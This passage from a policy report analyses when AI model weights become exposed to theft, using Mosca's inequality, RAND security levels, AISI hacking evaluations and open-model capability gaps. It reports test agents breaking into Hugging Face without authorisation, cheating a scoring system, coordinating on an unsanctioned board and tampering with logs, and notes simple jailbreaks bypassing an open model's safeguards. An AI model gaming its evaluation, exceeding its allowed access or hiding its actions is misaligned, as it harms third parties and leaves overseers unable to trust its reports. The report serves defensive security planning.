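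Amodei's explanation of the delay supports the same conclusion, since Anthropic judged that its security in autumn 2026 was too weak for its next model. Other companies may have better security, but the public cannot tell.

The main argument against moving faster is that high security slows research. RAND says that even SL4 requires companies to give up much more productivity and convenience than lower levels do. Its experts disagreed especially sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The lost productivity and convenience also matter because of competition. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

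Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead over Chinese models. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead and nothing else mattered, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks of security work. A smaller reduction could still justify the delay, because it also gives Anthropic time to work on alignment, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards, and because Anthropic would lose less ground if competitors slowed down too. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage within the countries that adopted it, but not the disadvantage relative to China.

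Better design can also reduce the conflict between security and research. Most researchers need to run a model and study its answers, which they can do through a restricted interface without being able to copy the weights. The SL5 draft follows this approach by limiting the most restricted area to machines that need direct access to the weights, and it lets researchers try new code more freely on the wider protected network. Some work would still suffer, especially research on a model's internal workings, because the draft requires someone to test and approve all code before it runs on machines with direct access to the weights.

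The experts who think nothing can stop OC5 object instead that the money would be wasted. They may be right about a state willing to spend $1 billion on one theft. But the most capable states can afford only a handful of such operations, and they have many other targets. If a company's defences raise the cost of a theft from $10 million to $1 billion, far fewer attackers will try.

Companies can adopt these measures in stages. The travel limits, supervised rooms and slower code approval that researchers dislike most can be put off until a model needs SL5. Work on chip features and building sites has to start early, but it has little effect on anyone's daily work. A company that doubts it will ever need SL5 could reasonably pay for the chip features and sites now and leave the rest until later.

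## Evidence on how fast AI is strengthening attackers

An AI company that puts off its most disruptive security measures until a model needs them is relying on a guess about how quickly attackers will improve. Forecasters can count the qubits and gates a quantum attack needs, but nobody can make the same count for breaking into a company, which has many ways in and keeps changing its systems. The best evidence about the time to attack, z, comes from tests in which AI models try to hack practice targets and from incidents in which AI has attacked real ones.

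### How long a task AI can finish alone

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, has tested AI models since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

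Success rates become less informative as they approach 100%, so AISI also measures how long a task each model can handle. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, each task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes of an expert's work.

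In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend.

Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and similar data on software engineering from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply 4.2 months. The evidence is much thinner for long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test couldn't show its limit. It did so under a cap on how much text it could process, which AISI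 imposes to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can complete.

Developers' own tests suggest that progress comes in jumps. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, though far ahead of another recent model, Opus 4.8. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level on its risk scale, in its forthcoming Astra model. According to scores OpenAI later published, listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model reached 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version covering June to August 2026, possibly because its training data described the older flaws.

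### Breaking into simulated companies

A real intrusion consists of many such tasks in a row. AISI tests whether models can complete such a sequence on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An early range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. However, AISI had planted the weaknesses, and the network had no active defences.

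AISI's next test was much harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months on the simulation with help from a security firm, and the UK's NCSC helped review the design. The models started outside with no password and had to gain full control of the research department's machines.

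GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had earlier posted the best result on another test, The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of the test that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

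The result has important limits, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.
- One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines without first breaking through the outer ones.

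The test's lack of a response team matters most for the theft of model weights, because copying a very large file takes time and a watchful company may notice. The router mistake also made the test easier than AISI intended. But specialists built this network carefully and still missed the mistake, so a busy company with thousands of machines probably has several like it.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, covers 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in part of a common browser. Neither model solved any challenge in the group that Irregular expected to be hardest, and GPT-6 Astra did not defeat a fully hardened target. Irregular's other difficulty ratings were a poor guide, since GPT-5.6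 Sol did slightly better on "Hard" challenges (17%) than on "Easy" ones (14%). People who design defences may be similarly bad at guessing which ones will stop an AI.

In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, the newer model scored 52% and the older one 51%. At least on this one set of tests, AI has therefore improved much faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection.

### What a doubling time leaves out

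A naive way to calculate z is to convert RAND's staffing figures for each tier of attacker into the hours of work in one whole operation, then extend AISI's trend until models can do tasks that long. The table shows how long that would take, assuming that models could reliably do 12-hour tasks in mid-2026 and that "several" weeks, months or years means three.

| Attacker tier | Expert labour in one operation | Wait if length doubles every 8 months | Wait if it doubles every 4.7 months |
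|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 120 hours | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| OC3 | 5,000 hours | 5.8 years | 3.4 years |
| OC4 | 200,000 hours | 9.3 years | 5.5 years |
| OC5 | 6 million hours | 12.6 years | 7.4 years |

These numbers would be unreliable as deadlines. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction or a law, and the table extrapolates the curve from tasks of a few hours to projects that take a thousand people several years.

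The waits could easily be too long, because an attacker doesn't need a model that can carry out a whole operation alone. A large operation is mostly a collection of smaller jobs, such as searching one program for flaws, and attackers can give those jobs to many copies of a model at once. A human expert can direct the copies and do whatever they can't.

They could also be too short. Each of AISI's tasks contains a weakness to find, but a well-defended company may have none that the attacker can reach. A real intrusion may also require more reliability than the tests do. If it takes ten steps in a row and the model gets one try at each, an 80% success rate per step gives the model an 11% chance of finishing. In a test, a failed try uses a little computing and the model can try again, but at a defended company it may set off an alarm that lets the company close the route.

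The doubling time is therefore good evidence that skilled hacking labour is rapidly becoming cheaper and more plentiful. It is little help in predicting when any particular company's defences will fail. Tests such as Zero Energy would be more useful for that if defenders were added.

### Attacks on real targets

Real attacks have lagged behind the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates in September 2026, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

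Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers took software meant for authorised security testing, in which AI agents operate ordinary hacking tools, and used it against organisations in several industries. Many ran it on cheap open models or bought illegal access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, though the agents let them attack faster, more persistently and at greater scale.

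So far, AI seems to be making many weak attackers more active, which is far from letting a criminal group do what only a state could do before. The NCSC expects worse. In the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), it warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, with no human attacker involved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying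 to learn how the test, ExploitGym, was scored. The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the record isn't fully reliable.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This is direct evidence that hundreds of agents can sustain a joint operation against a real company for days without a person directing them. It is also a reason to check how a model got its score before using it to estimate z.

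Other organisations had smaller incidents. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its riskiest evaluations until it had tightened their internet access and monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An AI company therefore has to consider the risk from agents it runs itself, because an agent inside the company, like a disgruntled employee, is already past the outer defences.

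### How AI moves an attacker up a tier

AI moves attackers up a tier by letting them spend a little money on work that used to take skilled people and time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. On price alone, a hobbyist with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for five runs, and a criminal group with the OC3 budget of $1 million could pay for almost 6,000.

The hobbyist can't buy them, because AISI tested the model without the safeguards that apply to customers. Anthropic handles the same problem by selling one model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

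These restrictions delay attackers only until an equally capable open model appears, because anyone can download an open model's weights and remove its safeguards. An attacker who stole a restricted model's weights wouldn't have to wait. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time of its mid-2026 tests, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the gap stays the same, an open model could match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The later date is the better guess for an attack on a whole network, since open models were further behind on AISI's ranges than on its short tasks. But AISI doesn't know whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, so the gap could widen.

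AI also makes it easier for attackers to try more often. If each attempt has a 2% chance, going from 20 attempts to 200 raises the chance of at least one success from 33% to 98%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which the Zero Energy results make doubtful. In those results, one model failed every time and two others succeeded in every completed run, so a better model helped far more than extra attempts would have. Extra attempts help mainly when the attacker spreads them over many targets or routes.

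Attackers can also use new flaws sooner. When a software maker publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. If a company takes 14 days to install fixes and an attacker needs ten days to build a working attack, the company is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

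The strongest states already employ excellent specialists, but only enough for a few top-priority operations at a time. If AI did half of the specialists' work, the same staff could run roughly twice as many operations. An AI company that ranked too low on a state's target list to be attacked in 2024 might then be attacked, even if the state's methods hadn't improved.

### What AI does not supply

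An AI model can't physically enter a data centre, set up radio equipment outside one or swap a chip on its way from the factory. It can write a convincing message to an employee, but recruiting a spy usually takes money, leverage and somebody to manage the relationship for months. AI also doesn't give a criminal group the access to telephone networks or the protection from arrest that a state can provide.

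A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that these gaps will matter more over time. If attackers and defenders can find software flaws with similar tools, the advantage comes from what people still do better, such as applying niche skills, combining hacking with physical action, and working through insiders. States are much better at all of these than hobbyists.

AI should therefore close the gap between the lower tiers faster than the gap between OC3 and OC5. It also threatens some defences sooner than others. A company that keeps its weights on ordinary internet-connected servers depends on having few software flaws and configuration mistakes, which the new models are good at finding. At RAND's SL5, a company stores most copies on a network with no outside connection, so an attacker still needs a person or equipment inside the building, however good its AI is.

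### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they often get them first. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and in June extended the programme to Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). OpenAI followed in November with a model trained to find flaws and develop fixes (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. When a maker fixes a flaw before an attacker finds it, everyone who installs the fix benefits permanently.

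According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a June analysis of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was a large improvement over earlier models at writing attacks. It was unclear whether it was also much better at finding flaws in practice, because Project Glasswing had sharply increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

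Finding a flaw is also only a defender's first step. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. If an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attacker can try another target, but a hospital whose agent makes a mistake while changing live systems may lose access to its patient records for a day. Soghoian's fear that a rushed change of cryptography could cause outages applies equally to software updates installed by people, and a company told to install them within hours has little time for testing.

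Machine-checked software would avoid part of this race. A programmer or an AI writes a mathematical proof that a program can never make a certain kind of error, and a computer checks every step. Attackers can't exploit an error that the proof rules out, however capable their models become. But the proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify, and it doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password or bribing an administrator.

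AI companies are in a better position than most defenders because they can use their strongest models to attack their own networks months before outsiders get anything similar. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests also using models to detect intrusions and respond to them automatically. Both uses would help defenders at the stage of an attack where the newest models still look weakest, since those models have barely improved at evading detection.

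### Whether z is one date, several dates or a slope

A 2,048-bit RSA key will pose the same problem in 2035 as it does today. A machine that can solve it for one key can solve it for any other, so it makes sense to ask when the first such machine will exist. Company networks, by contrast, differ from each other and change over time, and attackers differ in what they can spend. A single z for the theft of model weights would have to average over these differences and would be wrong for almost everyone.

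The evidence suggests that the cost of defeating any fixed defence falls as models improve, sometimes abruptly, so different attackers can afford it at different times. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't succeed, while the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A planner can use the slope to estimate a separate date for each combination of defence and attacker. For a poorly maintained network facing an ordinary criminal, z has already passed. For a network like Zero Energy with no one monitoring it, z has passed for attackers with either of the two Astra models without safeguards, and may come in the first half of 2027 for those who depend on open models. No public test has yet shown an AI defeating a fully hardened company with an alert security team, so the date for that case is still a matter of judgement.

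Waiting for a warning is risky because attack capability can jump from one generation of models to the next. Every attack by GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy network failed, but the next generation of models got in every time. A company that had tested a similar network with GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that it had years left.

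## Applying the deadline arithmetic to model weights

Under Mosca's inequality, an organisation should worry if x + y > z. For an AI company, x is the shelf life of its weights, y is the time it needs to build better protection, and z is the time until attackers can get through its current protection. Rough values exist for y and z, but the company still needs one for x. The rule is also hard to apply because Mosca designed it for secrets an attacker can record today and read later, and a thief usually can't do that with weights. No published work appears to apply the inequality to weights, so the derivations below are this report's own.

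| | Encrypted data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf life (x) | From days to decades, depending on the content | Probably 3 to 14 months, depending mainly on how fast open models catch up |
| Migration time (y) | From one software update to 15 years or more | About two to five years for SL5 |
| Time to attack (z) | One uncertain date for each algorithm | A different date for each attacker and each defence, already past for some |
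| What an attacker can do before z | Record the data | Record encrypted transfers or plant access for later |
| What the owner can do before z | Protect new data only | Delay, delete or alter the weights |

### How long weights stay worth stealing

A model's shelf life depends on what other developers publish, unlike a medical record's, which depends on the patient. Once anyone can download an equally good open model, guarding the original achieves very little. RAND leaves models that are already public out of its study for this reason. For weights, x is therefore the time for which guarding them makes a difference, though the model may stay dangerous for much longer.

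Several researchers have measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. By this measure, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI's own general index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability is wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put it at six to seven months in October.

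*How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds that the answer depends on whether the questions are public.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Various | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Various | 8 to 10 months |

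The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which can make their models look closer to the best than they are.

GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, shows how hard it is to say when an open model has caught up. It came out in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) finds that both models are strong at building complete attacks on their own. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and Mythos Preview 165, and warns that some scores rest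 on only a few tests. By that index, open models still hadn't caught up after six months.

An open model can be dangerous well before it catches up. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes having GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

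All of these estimates count from the day a closed model goes on sale, but a thief could take it earlier. If a company tests and uses a model internally for four months before release, the range of 3 to 10 months becomes 7 to 14. This hidden period may grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the company and less from selling access.

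A much higher figure is hard to justify while developers keep publishing strong open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. The money a thief saves also shrinks quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers put additional computing into running models rather than training them. A stolen model would then be worth what it costs to train an equivalent one, and that cost falls about fourfold a year. A model that cost $200 million to train would save a thief $50 million after one year and about $3 million after three. The thief would also have to pay to run it, which at scale could cost far more than the training.

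Two things could make x longer. Developers might stop publishing their strongest open models, perhaps because governments forbid it. A thief could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research and keep that head start after the model is out of date. The examples below set x to three years, which is high for today's conditions but makes the differences between the calculations easy to see.

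### Recorded transfers

Suppose an AI company copies a new model between data centres over an encrypted link that uses X25519 to establish keys, and an attacker records the transfer. Suppose also that the weights stay worth stealing for three years (x = 3), the company needs four years to replace X25519 on that link (y = 4), and the attacker will be able to break X25519 a year and a half from now (z = 1.5).

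Mosca's arithmetic applies here unchanged. The exposure window lasts 5.5 years, from z − x (year −1.5) to y (year 4). If someone records a transfer today, the company can't do anything about that recording, and whoever holds it can decrypt it in year 1.5, when the weights will still have value for another year and a half.

Real companies should do much better than this, because replacing key establishment on one link may take only a software update and a more realistic shelf life is about a year. With x = 1 and y = 1, the last vulnerable recording loses its value at the end of 2028, so a quantum computer would have to arrive within two years to matter. No published forecast makes that likely. Quantum computers threaten weights far less than they threaten medical records, because weights go out of date so fast.

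The December 2026 warnings complicate this. If AI has found a practical attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that also works against X25519, z is already zero, and every transfer from the past year is exposed, as is every transfer until the upgrade. The cost of storage wouldn't deter an attacker, since magnetic tape for a two-terabyte recording costs about $10. A company that moves weights over links that rely on X25519 should switch to hybrid key establishment now.

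In the SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues, traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so an attacker has to defeat both. For weights that travel on encrypted drives, staff can deliver the AES-256 key separately, which leaves no public-key step for a quantum computer to attack.

### Direct theft

Most of the attack routes RAND lists involve getting into the systems that hold or run the weights. An attacker who can't get in yet has nothing to store for later, so the deadline calculation has to change.

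Suppose a company finishes a model in year a, and its weights are worth stealing until year a + x. An attacker can steal them only between year z, when the attacker learns to defeat the present protection, and year y, when the new protection is in place. The weights are therefore exposed only where these two periods overlap, from the later of a and z to the earlier of a + x and y.

If a model is finished today (a = 0) and the other numbers stay the same, it is worth stealing from year 0 to year 3. The attacker can steal it from year 1.5 to year 4, so the two periods overlap for 1.5 years, from year 1.5 to year 3. Mosca's formula, x + y − z, gives 5.5 years, more than three times as long.

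The result depends on when the company finishes the model:

| Model finished in year | Worth stealing until year | Exposed during years | Length of exposure | Value lost if stolen at the first chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | never | none | none |
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 to 4 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 5 | 2 to 4 | 2 years | 3 years |
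| 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 to 4 | 0.5 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 7 | never | none | none |

The last two columns differ because a thief needs to succeed only once. A model finished six months before the new protection is exposed for only six months, but a thief who steals it in that time has it for its whole useful life. A company about to finish its new defences should therefore think hard about holding back a new model until they are ready.

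Leading AI companies finish new models so often that they almost always have one worth stealing. Each company as a whole is therefore exposed continuously from z to y, a period of y − z, or 2.5 years. The shelf life of individual models doesn't change this period, because even if each model were worth stealing for only six months, attackers could then steal its successor.

Direct theft is therefore possible if y > z, the same test as for digital signatures. If the company can finish its new protection in one year, before the attacker is ready in year 1.5, nobody can steal anything this way. Recorded transfers would still be exposed, because x + y would be 4 and z only 1.5.

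Mosca's formula is still useful when a company fails the test for direct theft. A thief can reach a model while it still has value if the company finishes it between year z − x and year y, a period of x + y − z, or 5.5 years. If the company finishes two models a year, 11 are exposed. Their combined exposure lasts only 2.5 years, because a thief can copy several at once.

### Access planted in advance

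An attacker who can't steal the weights yet may still be able to prepare by hiding a program on the company's machines, tampering with a chip before delivery or getting a spy hired. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the most capable states bring "access developed over decades" to an operation. Their draft is meant to stop such attackers, so this assumption is a reason to plan for planted access, but it doesn't show how common such access is.

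Suppose an attacker hides a program on a company's machines today. The program can't yet send out two terabytes undetected, but in a year and a half the attacker will have tools that can (z = 1.5). The company finishes its new protection in one year (y = 1), so it passes the test for direct theft because y is less than z. But if the program survives the upgrade and the company takes two more years to find it, the attacker can use it to steal the weights from year 1.5 to year 3.

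If c is the time between finishing the new protection and removing the last of the old access, the company is exposed if y + c > z. This has the same form as Mosca's inequality, with c in place of the shelf life. In the example, y + c is 3, so the exposure lasts 1.5 years. With the slower, four-year migration, removing the old access two years after the migration ends would lengthen the exposure from 2.5 years to 4.5.

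A hidden program that an attacker has planted is worse than recorded traffic in one respect, because it can reach models the company trains after the upgrade. Hybrid key establishment protects every message sent after the upgrade, even if the attacker has years of old recordings. But the company can find and remove the program, which it can't do with recordings the attacker already has.

A late defence therefore has to include a search for whatever is already inside. RAND's SL3 includes frequent checks for signs of a break-in, sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, and comparisons of each system with a clean reference copy. At SL4 the company continually checks every device with access. A software comparison can miss a tampered chip or a break-in that happened before the reference copy was made, and none of these checks would find a spy with a legitimate job.

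Starting again is safer. The company can install software from sources it has checked, issue new passwords and keys, buy new hardware for the most sensitive machines, and screen everyone before giving them access. If it saves time by copying its old software and accounts into a new shielded building, the attacker may keep their access. A strict physical limit on outgoing data helps in either case, because it slows theft even if nobody finds the attacker's program.

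### Which number matters most

The table starts from the same example and changes one number at a time.

| Numbers used | Today's model exposed to direct theft | Company exposed to direct theft | Window for recorded transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 4, z = 1.5 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| x = 1 | none | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| y = 3 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| y = 2 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 3.5 years |
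| z = 0.5 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 years |
| z = 3 | none | 1 year | 4 years |

Finishing the security work a year sooner helps the company as a whole exactly as much as having the attacker arrive a year later. But finishing in three years instead of four makes no difference for today's model, which will be worthless by year 3. Slow measures such as buildings and chips therefore mostly protect models that don't exist yet.

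Estimates of y for SL5 vary by a few years. Thiergart (2025) said in a May 2025 talk (*Security*) that the SL5 Task Force wanted the level to be an option for US companies within three years, or by May 2028. Ten months after the talk, the task force's draft gave 2028 or 2029, which could be up to 19 months after the original target. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of an earlier talk, suggests SL5 could take five years of research and development.

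Estimates of z vary more. If RAND is right that only SL5 would stop the most capable states, z is already zero for them. The company is then exposed for all of y, which is two to three years on the task force's timetable and five years on the longer estimate. For a criminal group that relies on open models and attacks an unmonitored network like Zero Energy, z might end between March and June 2027. If the company needs a year to add round-the-clock monitoring, it is exposed for about six to nine months. Nobody has a good estimate of z for a fully hardened company with an alert security team.

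Uncertainty about z therefore affects the answer most, but y is the number a company can plan around. The company can also influence z, unlike an organisation preparing for a quantum computer. Removing stray copies of the weights or giving fewer people access might take a few months. If that held the attacker off for an extra year, it would reduce exposure as much as finishing the whole programme a year early, probably for far less money. IFP, a US think tank, points out that defenders usually adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they need evaluations and approvals first. This is another reason to begin with measures that need little evaluation or approval.

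### Where the comparison breaks down

The calculations treat y as the day exposure ends. This is roughly true in cryptography, because NIST has published standards and an engineer can check whether a link uses ML-KEM. AI companies have no agreed equivalent, and RAND's experts disagreed about what the highest security levels require, so two companies could both announce that they had reached SL5 and have very different protection.

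A company's defences also have no single moment of failure, as an algorithm might, so a yearly chance of theft is often more realistic than a fixed z. Suppose the chance is 10% a year under the present protection and 2% a year under the new one, which takes four years to build. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 36%. Finishing a year earlier would reduce this to 30%, a bigger improvement than making the new protection perfect but still taking four years, which would reduce it only to 34%.

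Including people and buildings also changes how to calculate y. Against an attacker who can use every route, new protection works only once its slowest part is finished. Suppose staff screening takes one year, a shielded building two and new chips three. Then y is three years, and finishing the building sooner doesn't help against that attacker, though it does give earlier protection against weaker attackers who can't exploit the chips. A company also can't contract a supplier to deliver a strong security culture by a set date. *Implications of the AI security gap* says such a culture takes a long time to establish, especially in a company that didn't prioritize security from the start.

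Unlike the owner of a recorded secret, the owner of a model can delay it until the protection is ready, or delete it. In the example, a model planned for year 3.5 but held back until year 4 is never exposed to direct theft, though planted access could still reach it. If the company deletes today's model in year 1, after its successor arrives, a thief who gets in at year 1.5 won't find it. Deletion is harder if customers still depend on the old model, and it doesn't work for the techniques behind a model, which RAND describes as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

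A company may be able to alter the weights so that a partial theft is useless. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes this for a model divided into stages that run one after another. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The owner can change the first to 4 and the second to 1.5, and the model still multiplies by 6. A thief who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it has 2 and 1.5, which multiply to 3 instead of 6. For real stages, which contain enormous numbers of weights, the owner uses random transformations that cancel out in the same way, then discards the record of each one.

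Changing the weights regularly would help most against slow theft. If the owner changed them every day, a thief who copied them over 39 days to avoid notice would have pieces of 39 versions, which wouldn't fit together. It would not protect against someone who copies every stage between two changes or takes a complete backup.

### The case for calendar deadlines

A date is useful for work that nobody can rush, such as designing chips and shielded buildings. AI companies could set one to tell suppliers when demand will arrive, as the US government did for post-quantum cryptography. This would be especially useful if several companies chose the same date.

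Dates are also harder to dispute. US agencies made little progress while they had planning rules but no firm deadline, and the same could happen to an AI company that has only a general promise to improve. A date doesn't depend on a test of a model's abilities, so it still applies if the test misses something.

The weakness of a calendar deadline is that it doesn't adjust to how AI develops. If a company sets a deadline of 2029 but in 2027 trains a model that can automate AI research, the model will be poorly protected for two years. If such models don't arrive until 2035, the company may have spent heavily on security features that are out of date before it needs them.

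No agreed standard for SL5 exists, so a deadline has to name specific pieces of work. If the deadline is "SL5 by the end of 2028", the company decides what counts, but other people can check whether an outside inspector has approved a shielded building by that date. Someone also needs the authority to bring the date forward, as NIST plans to do for post-quantum cryptography.

### The case for capability triggers

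A trigger requires stronger protection once a model has a specified ability, whenever that happens. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that a natural deadline for having security ready is when AI agents have strong research and engineering abilities of their own. A stolen model with those abilities might improve itself or other systems, so the damage could keep growing.

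A company that uses triggers doesn't have to forecast when its models will become dangerous, or pay for shielded buildings if they never do. According to Lawfare, developers' frameworks already track abilities including hacking, biology, persuasion and AI research.

The difficulty is that a company may get too little warning. Suppose tests during training show that a model will cross the threshold in three months. A company that has finished its preparations and needs six months to switch to SL5 has to pause for three months. One that hasn't prepared and needs three years has to pause for 33 months, and competition would put it under great pressure to break its promise.

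A trigger also needs a trusted test, run by someone other than the company. Under the SL5 draft, each organisation chooses the thresholds for its own models. That is reasonable for a voluntary draft, but a company that would lose money when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to set it high. The rule must also commit the company to stop training or keep the model locked away if the protection isn't ready, because otherwise crossing the threshold has no effect.

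Most existing triggers depend on how dangerous the company's own model is. The calculations are a reason to add one for attackers' tools, because z can arrive while the company's models stay the same. A company could agree to tighten its security when any AI model breaks into a simulated, actively defended network like the company's. The best closed models would probably do this first. Attackers who rely on open models would gain the same capability about four to seven months later if the gap AISI measured holds, and AISI describes that gap as preparation time for defenders. A company that needs six months to respond might be ready anywhere from a month early to two months late. This trigger gives no warning of a state that has built or stolen an equally good model.

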